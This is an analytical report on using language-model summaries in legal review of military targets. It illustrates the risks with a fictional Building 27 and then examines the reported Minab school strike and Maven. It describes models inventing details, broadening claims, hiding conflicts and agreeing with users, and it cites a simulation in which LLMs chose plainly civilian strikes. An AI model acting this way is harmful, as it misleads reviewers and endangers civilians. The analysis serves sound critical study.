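A summary that omits uncertainty can also make contrary evidence look too strong. The evidence from the intercepted call depends on two judgements, that the man was probably a soldier and that he likely meant Building 27. Each has a probability of 55% to 80%. If they are independent, the chance that both are right is between 30% and 64%, which ranges from "unlikely" to "likely". A summary stating that "a soldier said his company had left Building 27" would overstate the case against the strike.

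The Directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which reflects the quality of the evidence behind it, and tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence. An analyst might judge an event likely but have low confidence because the judgement rests on one informant. This avoids confusion in the original report, but it puts the warning about weak evidence in a separate sentence, which a summary can omit.

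### Claims broader than the records

The misleading summary turns trucks seen on two days into trucks that "are based there". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured this type of change in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific abstracts and articles.

Researchers counted three ways that machine-written summaries broaden a claim. The most frequent was dropping a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a finding about patients in general. The others were moving a result from the past tense to the present and turning a description into a recommendation. The same changes can occur in a target file: "trucks on two days" becomes "trucks", "was used in April" becomes "is used", and "troops sleep there" becomes "the building should be attacked".

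Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad claim of these kinds. Given a simple request to summarize them, ChatGPT-4o made such claims in 65 of its summaries. Across the test conditions, the share of summaries with such claims exceeded that of the originals by 45 to 60 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o, 69 to 73 for Meta's Llama 3.3, and 26 to 67 for the Chinese model DeepSeek. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

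Peters and Chin-Yee also collected experts' summaries of the same material, written for a medical digest. These were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

These percentages are not error rates for target files, because a scientific abstract is one edited text with a stated conclusion, while a target file contains many fragments by different people. The researchers also checked only whether a claim went beyond the original, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim. I expect the same broadening in intelligence summaries, because "was" and "some" are as easy to drop from a sighting as from a medical result, but these figures don't measure how often it happens there.

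It is also unclear how far the results apply to current models. The newer models in the study, tested in March 2025, tended to do worse than the older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Claude, which did best in this test, is no longer in Maven, and the study did not include the models that replaced it. A buyer would need to repeat the test on the versions it uses.

Other studies are more favourable to the models. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* cites work in which several models summarised news articles about as well as people did. It also cites early results suggesting much the same for long documents, and a good result on US defence procurement documents. A model can score well on overall quality and still drop a date or a qualifying word, since readers grading news summaries may care more about clarity and coverage.

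The Pentagon has published a figure for the time saved on a related task, validating civilian information. According to Shoker and Dorsey (2026) in *Testing the Limits*, it claims that an AI assistant and a map layer of such information for Maven cut the time needed by 97% in an Army exercise. They point out that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

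### One source counted four times

The four human-source reports in the Building 27 file all trace back to one informant, whose account three other offices repeated. In a summary, "four human-source reports" sounds like four people. The reports differ in date, author and wording, so a model given only their text may be unable to detect that they share an origin.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that Building 27 is a barracks, and the informant is three times as likely to report a barracks if it is one as if it isn't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Four independent reports would raise them to 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), or almost 99%. Because the other three only repeat the first, the correct probability is still 75%. In the Directive's terms, the summary has raised the assessment from "likely" to "almost certain" without any new evidence.

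An analyst who keeps each statement's provenance, the trail back to its original source, can correct this error. A summary that gives only the number of reports omits that trail.

### Old facts, conflicts and inventions

The summary sentence "Recent calls discuss soldiers' pay and the movement of a company" combines calls about pay from February to April with a June call about the move. Because it describes them all as "recent", the reader can't tell that the June call may have made the earlier ones out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee's present-tense category covers the grammatical side of this problem, but a summary can get every tense right and still put the events in the wrong order.

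The same sentence hides a conflict. The man on the phone said that his company had left, which is evidence against a barracks, but "the movement of a company" suggests an active unit and so seems to support one. A model asked for a short, coherent account can easily produce one by choosing words that fit both sides. Wang and colleagues' test showed that models can handle disagreement badly even when given every document, though it did not measure how often they hide a conflict.

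None of the records mentions the armed guards, so the model invented them. A model may add such a detail because guards are common in texts about barracks. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a well-known civilian example, in which language models cited fictitious cases and lawyers used them in court. Inventions are dangerous, but a lawyer can at least check for them by comparing the summary with the records.

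Peters and Chin-Yee cite a separate test of news summaries that found misrepresentations in 15% of summaries by GPT models, 17% by Perplexity, 27% by Microsoft's Copilot and 34% by Google's Gemini. Misrepresentation covers more than invented facts, and these were consumer products answering questions about the news. Even so, the differences between products are a reason for a force to test the particular tool it has bought.

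### How the request tilts the answer

If an analyst asks for "a summary of the evidence that Building 27 is a militia barracks", a model that leaves out the intercepted call has done what the analyst asked. The lawyer who receives the summary may never see the request, and may mistake a one-sided summary for a balanced one. The model is much more likely to include the call if the analyst instead asks it to "summarise who has used Building 27, and when, including any records that disagree".

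When Peters and Chin-Yee added an instruction to be accurate, the odds of a broad claim almost doubled. For ChatGPT-4o on the medical abstracts, the number of summaries with such claims rose from 65 to 80. Asking the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, although that comparison covered only some of the models. The study did not test requests for particular details, such as the date of each sighting, so it does not show that those would fail.

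A model may also lean towards what its user seems to believe. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. Shoker and Dorsey write that optimising models to keep users engaged can also encourage users to defer to the models' output.

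For Building 27, the risk is greatest in a long conversation. An analyst who has spent an hour describing the building as a barracks might ask, "Doesn't that call refer to some other barracks?" This is possible, because the man did not name the place. A model that tends to agree with its user could leave the call out for that reason, and the finished summary would show no sign of the exchange.

### When the draft gives a legal view

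A model can also apply the law to the facts it has summarised. It might conclude from the misleading summary that Building 27 is a military objective because militia troops are based there. The legal reasoning would be sound if the facts were right, which makes the factual error easier to miss.

There is a good case for trying such tools. The West Point law professor Hitoshi Nasu told Federal News Network that legal advisers must absorb a large amount of information, sometimes in very little time. He was working with VISIMO, an AI company with an Air Force grant, on a tool that would help them focus on the most relevant parts of a target file and make fewer mistakes. A draft that showed the lack of evidence after April would be useful to any lawyer reviewing Building 27.

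Alex Heit, a vice president of VISIMO, wanted to go further and train a model on target packages, which consist of images and slides, to carry out legal reviews. The model would report that a step was right under the applicable law and that "we verified that", and a person would then decide. He suggested that another review might prevent errors like the bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which he attributed to mistaken coordinates. But a tool given only the target package can verify only that the package supports the conclusion. If the search had missed five contrary records, the tool could not detect the omission.

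The project was a proof of concept at the time of the interview, so it shows only that the Air Force was willing to fund the idea.

Kelsall and colleagues reviewed 140 papers on language models in civilian law and found that researchers usually reduced questions of compliance to yes or no. Only a few allowed answers such as "unclear". For Building 27 in July, "unclear" is probably the right answer, but a tool without that option would have to answer yes or no.

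The other weakness concerns explanations. One study in the review asked models whether online posts broke any of 11 definitions of hate speech, drawn from Canadian law and the rules of social media platforms. GPT-4 classified the posts well, but when the researchers also asked for reasons, it performed worse and invented more content. They thought their simple prompts might be the cause. Hate speech is very different from targeting, and GPT-4 is an old model, but the result is a reason not to treat a well-written justification as proof that the verdict is right. Kelsall and colleagues also argue that studies often ignore the institutions in which lawyers work, which limits what a practitioner can learn from a good score.

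### The claim that Maven drafts legal justifications

In March 2026, Military Times reported that Claude, inside Maven, ranked targets while "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike". The article gives no source for this claim. If the report is correct, lawyers in the Iran campaign may have been reviewing a machine's legal argument as well as its evidence.

The Guardian had published a weaker version of the claim on 3 March, three days after the war began. The think tank RUSI gives the article's date and original title on its page *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026). In the reposted article, *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*, Booth and Milmo (2026) write that Palantir's system uses "automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike". They too name no source for this, and they attribute the function to Palantir's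 system, not to Claude. Evaluating legal grounds is also different from writing a justification.

Other outlets then repeated the idea. The Decoder, a technology news site, credited it to the Guardian. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, wrote that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using AI for legal evaluation, among other things. Military Times may have had its own source, but a reader who treated all four accounts as independent would risk repeating the mistake made with the informant at Building 27.

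More detailed descriptions of Maven do not confirm the claim. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, names several tools that use language models. One analyses uploaded documents, another provides interactive assistants, and a third lets users build their own functions without writing code. The closest to legal work is a library of policies on sharing intelligence with foreign partners. None of the named tools drafts justifications for strikes, although Palantir's list of capabilities is not exhaustive and a user could presumably build a function that does.

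Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. The claim about automated justifications is therefore technically plausible but poorly supported. An official description of the function or an actual draft justification would be much better evidence.

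### A test of models choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether language models follow targeting law when they choose targets themselves. In each simulated crisis, six copies of one model played six invented countries over 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations that serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

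| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation contained 252 actions if every country used all its turns, so even Llama's civilian strikes made up only about 1.4% of the total. But the list plainly identified these targets as, for example, a refugee camp or a civilian hospital, and a careful adviser would not have proposed any of them. The only statistically reliable difference in civilian strikes per simulation was between Llama and Gemini.

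Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values are rough because each came from only three historical cases and did not account for the time of day or the number of people nearby. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, depending on the facts, and the simulation did not supply enough facts to determine whether these were.

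Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged violence, because half the options on the list were strikes. The study did not compare the models with human players, and the models were playing governments at war, not legal advisers. They also did not have to work out what a building was from incomplete records. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would summarise the file on Building 27. They do suggest that an off-the-shelf model can propose a plainly unlawful strike, so a lawyer should not take a model's failure to object as a sign that the target is lawful. Newer models may do better, but Shoker and Dorsey report that the safety tests AI companies run before selling a model do not cover the law of war or military decision support.

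## How lawyers and analysts read what the software gives them

If the misleading summary of Building 27 reaches the legal adviser, she might open the intercepted call or ask for the date of the latest photograph, or she might accept that the building is a barracks and move on to the estimate of civilian harm. Experiments on how people use machine output give some idea of which is more likely, although most tested students or members of the public on simpler tasks than reviewing a target file.

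### Wrong claims and missing ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two errors it can cause. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as when the lawyer relies on the invented armed guards. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the lawyer doesn't ask about families in the building because the summary mentions none.

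People can also reject a machine that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Both this and over-reliance on machines have contributed to deaths. In 2003 three people died in two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faulty automatic identification and partly to crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its crew had overridden a combat system that identified the plane correctly. Simply telling lawyers to distrust software could therefore cause mistakes too.

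Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or account one receives, whether from a machine or a person. A lawyer who has just read that Building 27 "is a militia barracks" may think the soldier's remark about his company leaving describes a routine troop movement. If she reads the call first, she is more likely to wonder whether the building is empty.

The lawyer can check the summary's mention of armed guards against the records, but the summary gives no sign that a vaccination list was left out. She would have to expect such a record, perhaps because she knows that displaced families often shelter in old army compounds, and then ask an analyst to search again.

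### The experiment with 206 law students

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI summaries and highlighting help people read legal documents. In early 2022 the researchers recruited 206 students from nine US law schools and gave them all the same three complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit. The AI model came from Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher that already used it commercially. Two of the four authors worked there, under an agreement that guaranteed academic freedom.

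The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. One group saw only the text of each complaint. Another also saw a one-sentence summary, for example that a company had tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false information. A third group had highlighting instead, with darker blue on the words that had most influenced the model when it wrote the summary. The fourth had both.

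Students answered multiple-choice questions about the facts and allegations, such as the state where a debt collector had an address. They also rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. The researchers recorded how long the students took and whether they scrolled to the end of each complaint. To estimate effort, they measured the length and complexity of the explanations and how much wording the students had copied from the complaint.

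Students without AI averaged 1,338 seconds, or just over 22 minutes, on all three complaints. Those with highlighting alone took 941 seconds, about 30% less. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both aids were slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% with both aids to 87.7% with the summary alone, and the differences were not statistically significant. The test for equal accuracy could rule out only differences of more than half a standard deviation, or roughly seven percentage points. Neither aid measurably changed the students' views on who should win, the effort they put into their explanations, or how often they read to the end.

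It is not clear why highlighting helped. Students who saw highlighted text did no better than the others on questions whose answers were highlighted, and nobody had trained the model to highlight text for readers. Nielsen and colleagues asked 68 students how well they thought they had done and found no reliable sign that AI had made them overconfident.

The experiment was easier than a target review in several ways. It used only summaries that two attorneys had both rated ready to publish, which were 58 of the 100 they rated. The full complaint stayed on screen, and there was no time limit. Students knew from the questions what to look for, so a student who had not found the debt collector's address knew to keep reading. The lawyer reviewing Building 27 has no such question to prompt her to look for information about vaccinations. The results therefore don't show how well readers cope with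 a summary that leaves out something important.

A summary did not help the students find details in the complaint any faster, so if summaries speed up target review, the most likely reason is that lawyers read fewer of the underlying records. Highlighting may be more useful to a lawyer who has those records, because it speeds up the reading itself. But it can mark only what the search returned, and in this case the search returned only one of the six contrary records.

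Practising lawyers may also behave differently from students. Nielsen and colleagues cite experiments in which judges and law students handled the same kind of legal task differently, although they think the two groups may differ less when finding facts in a document than when deciding a case. They also discuss a study by Stevenson and Doleac of real courts in Virginia, which introduced risk scores to help judges divert less dangerous offenders from prison. Judges often departed from the scores, showing more leniency to young defendants and less to Black defendants, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall.

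Experienced legal decision-makers therefore don't always defer to software. But a judge who rejects a risk score can draw on the rest of the case file, while the legal adviser may know nothing about Building 27 beyond the summary, so she has less information to check it against.

### Following advice about enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries is the largest experiment on a national-security task. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was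 right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to defer to it most. They scored each participant's AI background, based on knowledge, familiarity and experience, and estimated how often people at each level would switch answers after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% at the lowest level, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest level.

Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. The curve is therefore better evidence of who deferred to the AI than of who was wrong to defer. Among people who had done badly in practice and had little AI background, only about half of the switches that changed the outcome corrected a mistake. The share rose to nearly 70% among those with the most AI background.

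Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

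Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That would be a serious problem for a useful tool, but the figure is doubtful. They say it covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the cadets' total of 516 rounds almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the same answer. If so, the 45% figure greatly overstates algorithm aversion.

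West Point training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't establish that. The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use. Cadets knew more about AI and had been right in 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for AI knowledge and practice scores, so something else about the cadets or the timing probably mattered. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

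Participants in both studies also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had a judgement of their own to defend. A lawyer who starts with the summary has no earlier judgement, and anchoring could make her more likely to accept the summary's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test errors of omission. Their results are therefore better evidence of how a reader might respond to the invented guards than of whether she would notice that the vaccination list was missing.

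### When AI improved the analysis

An experiment by Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, came closer to the work of preparing a target file. Thirty people from a German master's programme in intelligence and security studies analysed 50 news articles. The subject was the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, for which governments had given conflicting explanations. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third were about something else. All of them contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a simple keyword search would also return the irrelevant ones.

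One group could ask questions in ordinary language, read automatic summaries, and see names, places and dates marked in the text. The control group had keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of summaries. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer factual questions, citing at least one source for each, and five more minutes to judge how likely various statements were to be true.

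The group with AI produced better assessments and gave probabilities closer to those of experts, but its members were no more confident in the sources. This supports the case for giving analysts and lawyers better search tools, especially when they have little time.

The sample was small, and one author worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The group with AI had all the tools at once, so the result doesn't show whether search or summaries helped more. Like the law students, the participants received a list of questions. Nitzl and colleagues warn that AI has limits with ambiguous and contradictory information, the kind a lawyer reviewing Building 27 would most need to understand.

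People who learned about a topic from an AI-written synthesis ended up with shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary web links, even when the facts were the same, according to Dataconomy's *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources* (2025). The researchers thought this was because people engaged less actively with the material. An analyst who knows the records less well would be less able to answer the lawyer's questions about them.

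A chatbot can also make its user more confident without making her better informed. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour did this, much as showing people evidence that confirmed their views did. Nitzl and colleagues found no rise in confidence, but their participants searched a fixed set of articles and got answers with sources attached. The conversation in which an analyst suggests that the soldier meant some other barracks is closer to the Princeton case.

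### Confidence labels, explanations and experience

In the aircraft experiments, the researchers described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. People in the large survey followed the first kind more often. For AI advice, the description mainly influenced people who already trusted AI more than average.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had the stronger description, while the matched public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, because the cadets responded to evidence of testing. That response is sensible if the label is accurate, but the researchers assigned labels and right answers separately, so an adviser labelled well-tested was no more likely to be right.

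A summary marked "high confidence" warrants as much caution as an unchecked image-recognition score. According to Washington Technology, one Anthropic official's main worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

Explanations can make people trust software more without making it more accurate. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study by Norkute and others in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the words that had influenced the model were highlighted, their average time fell from 148 to 83 seconds and they expressed more trust in the summaries. The study did not score how well they checked, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

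Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti that found people are less prone to automation bias when a tool encourages them to verify its output independently. Oversimplified or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. For Building 27, a link to the intercepted call would probably help the lawyer more than a paragraph on why the model classified the building as a barracks.

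A more accurate tool can make its users less careful. In a review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. As a hypothetical example, suppose one tool makes an important mistake in 10% of files and lawyers catch 80% of those mistakes, so 2% of files go forward with an uncorrected mistake. If a better tool makes such mistakes in only 4% of files, but lawyers relax and catch only 40% of them, 2.4% of files go forward with an uncorrected mistake. A buyer should therefore test the tool and its users together.

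In a small study that Nielsen and colleagues discuss, Choi and Schwarcz found that AI helped weaker students most on law exams and might have harmed the strongest. A senior legal adviser could therefore gain less from an AI-drafted analysis than a junior one.

*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues that analysts need basic training in judging AI output, but not the skills to build the tools. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that very brief training could backfire if it makes people comfortable with AI without teaching them where it fails. There is little public evidence that the Pentagon monitors how its tools affect users' judgement, and a former senior military official told Washington Technology that the rush to deploy them might be the reason.

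### How much time a reviewer has

A careful reader can help only if she has time to read. If ten lawyers split 1,000 target files in a day and each works 12 hours without a break, they have 7.2 minutes per file. These figures are hypothetical because armed forces do not publish how many lawyers review how many targets.

The law students without AI took about 7.4 minutes per complaint, which happens to be close to the 7.2 minutes per file, but they were reading a single document with the questions beside it. A lawyer reading at 250 words a minute would need 36 seconds for a 150-word summary of Building 27. If the 30 records behind it averaged 150 words each, she would need 18 minutes to read them. At 7.2 minutes per file, she could read the summary and choose a few records to check, but couldn't read all 30.

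The average could be misleading, because staff prepare many targets in advance. If lawyers had already reviewed 800 of the 1,000 files and needed only two minutes on each to confirm that nothing had changed, they would have 28 minutes for each of the remaining 200, enough to read all the records on Building 27. But two minutes might not be enough to notice that a building reviewed last year now houses families, so saving time this way would depend on a reliable way to flag changes.

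Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Press accounts of reviews in Gaza lasting only seconds are more alarming than that possibility, but Kahn and colleagues think those accounts are probably wrong.

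### The chance that one contrary record gets through

The losses in search, summary and reading combine. To illustrate with invented values, suppose that one contrary record, such as the food log, has a 0.9 chance of being in a connected store. If it is there, the search has a 0.8 chance of retrieving it. If it is retrieved, it has a 0.8 chance of appearing in the summary with its meaning intact, and if it does, the reviewer has a 0.7 chance of noticing it.

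0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.4032

The reviewer would notice the record about 40% of the time, even though no single step looks especially bad. Out of 1,000 such records, the reviewer would miss about 600.

| Step | Chance of success | Records remaining | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a connected store | 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| Retrieved | 0.8 | 720 | 180 |
| Survives the summary | 0.8 | 576 | 144 |
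| Noticed by the reviewer | 0.7 | 403 | 173 |

The reviewer may need only one contrary record to start asking questions. If she had an independent 40% chance of noticing each of six records, she would notice at least one about 95% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because one leading question kept five of the six records on Building 27 out of the results, and one rushed lawyer might miss any that remained.

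With the invented values, the reviewer's step is the one to improve first, because the chances are multiplied together and the same increase helps most where the starting value is lowest. Raising the reviewer's value from 0.7 to 0.8 brings the total to 46%, while raising retrieval from 0.8 to 0.9 brings it to 45%. The difference is small enough that improving retrieval could still be the better choice if it were much cheaper than giving lawyers more time.

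The answer changes if retrieval is as poor as it was for Building 27, where the search found one in six of the contrary records. Replacing 0.8 with one-sixth reduces the total to about 8%. A perfect summary and a perfectly attentive lawyer would raise it only to 15%, so the force should improve the search before it spends money on helping lawyers read the results.

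## What happened in Minab, Gaza and Somalia

An elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, had a history similar to that of the fictional Building 27. It stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US records still classed it as military when US forces destroyed it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The public knows more about the records behind this strike than about those behind any single strike in Gaza or Somalia, although most of the detail comes from anonymous officials.

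### The strike and its victims

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the two-storey school and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. A surviving teacher quoted by Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian harm, said the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m. and the next less than a minute later. The school had just told parents that it was closing because war had begun, and many had half an hour or less to fetch their children.

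The death toll varies by source. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a total of 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers, and said this replaced an earlier total of 168. Airwars, in a page updated on 8 October, names at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The page also gives an older minimum of 152, which counts only the deaths that Airwars could match to sources independent of the Iranian government. Airwars' count of 157 named dead is probably the best figure available.

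### What the records showed

US intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show how it changed. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, according to The New York Times (2026). The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. A 2018 image in the Los Angeles Times' analysis shows a soccer pitch, play markings and rows for school assembly. Just Security notes that the school had an online presence for years. This evidence is public and doesn't depend on anyone's account of the Pentagon's investigation.

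At least one US analyst noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the June reporting on the note.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the fence, the entrances and the play markings had appeared. If the figure is right, the age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation, because a clear image from 2019 should have shown a school. Perhaps nobody checked it for signs of a school, or the military label was older than the image and nobody compared the two.

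The Defense Intelligence Agency then passed its data to US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the war. The agency's "target coding" still labelled the building as military at that point, according to people who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times. Just Security writes that Centcom officers reportedly drew up the coordinates from this old data without checking it against current images.

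Several people told the Washington Post that the school building was on a US target list (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "lists of verified targets" that planners had selected in advance. The senator relied partly on press reports, so his letter does not independently confirm them. If the lists were described that way, a reader could easily have taken "verified" to mean that someone had looked at the building recently.

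### What Maven added

People involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and that it was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Their account doesn't establish how much of the recommendation came from a ranking program and how much from the people using it, or whether Claude or any other language model handled the Minab records.

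In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which included matching each target to the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. This claim is about preparing the lists, not about the time a lawyer had for each file.

The officials said the White House's demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, an average of about 430 a day. Minab was among the targets approved for the first day, the busiest of the campaign, though planners had also had longer to prepare that day's list than any later one. By July, Centcom's commander was telling Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted",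 according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites.

The officials said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. Nobody has explained where that expectation came from. An analyst who believes the software checks dates will assume a date is fine if no alert appears. Experiments on automation bias have mostly not tested this kind of error, called an error of omission.

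A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no sign its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. Palantir may be right about the contract, but evidently not everyone using Maven knew what they were responsible for. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies of this kind.

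### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

Three sources said that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams, a news site relaying CNN's July report. The officers put the targets on the strike list anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school, Cohen wrote in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

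This seems to contradict the account in which staff waited for a warning from Maven that never came. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the separate platform used to develop targets and were not copied into Maven, or if senior commanders saw them and junior staff did not. No public source shows which explanation is right. The answer affects the remedy, because copying alerts into Maven would help an analyst who had not seen them but would do little to stop a commander who had read the alert and gone ahead.

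It also isn't clear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first day of a new campaign. If outside agencies did vet the target, they missed a school with a painted playground, which would also be worrying.

### The civilian-harm team

Staff who worked on preventing civilian casualties might have asked who was in the building. The Biden administration built up teams for this work after a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Their work included mapping where civilians lived and gathered, estimating how many might be present and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. The wider programme began in 2022, and *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

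Hegseth's cuts reduced these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon, according to people who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the staff shortage and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations, so restoring the team to ten people would not by itself have led it to review the school.

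The review had become routine but was never mandatory. The Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. There is a fairly strong case that it would have, since mapping the civilian surroundings includes looking for schools, and the school in Minab was visible in commercial images and online. But one person, or even ten, could not have mapped the surroundings of 1,000 targets in a few days, so whether they would have reached Minab depends on how early they started.

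### People or software

Several former officials put the blame mainly on people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to check its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. O'Connor reports that former officials said AI-supported systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

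That defence is weaker than it sounds, because a program that ranks targets without checking the age of its data can work as intended and still make a strike based on an old mistake more likely. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI copies the way the military already works, he said, it can lead to the same error faster. He also pointed out that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm.

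The evidence on Minab fits Lewis's account best. The wrong label existed before Maven, and people had several chances to correct it over about a decade. Maven reportedly shortened the final stage, when a person might still have opened a recent image, and gave some users the false impression that the software had checked the data.

### What remains unpublished

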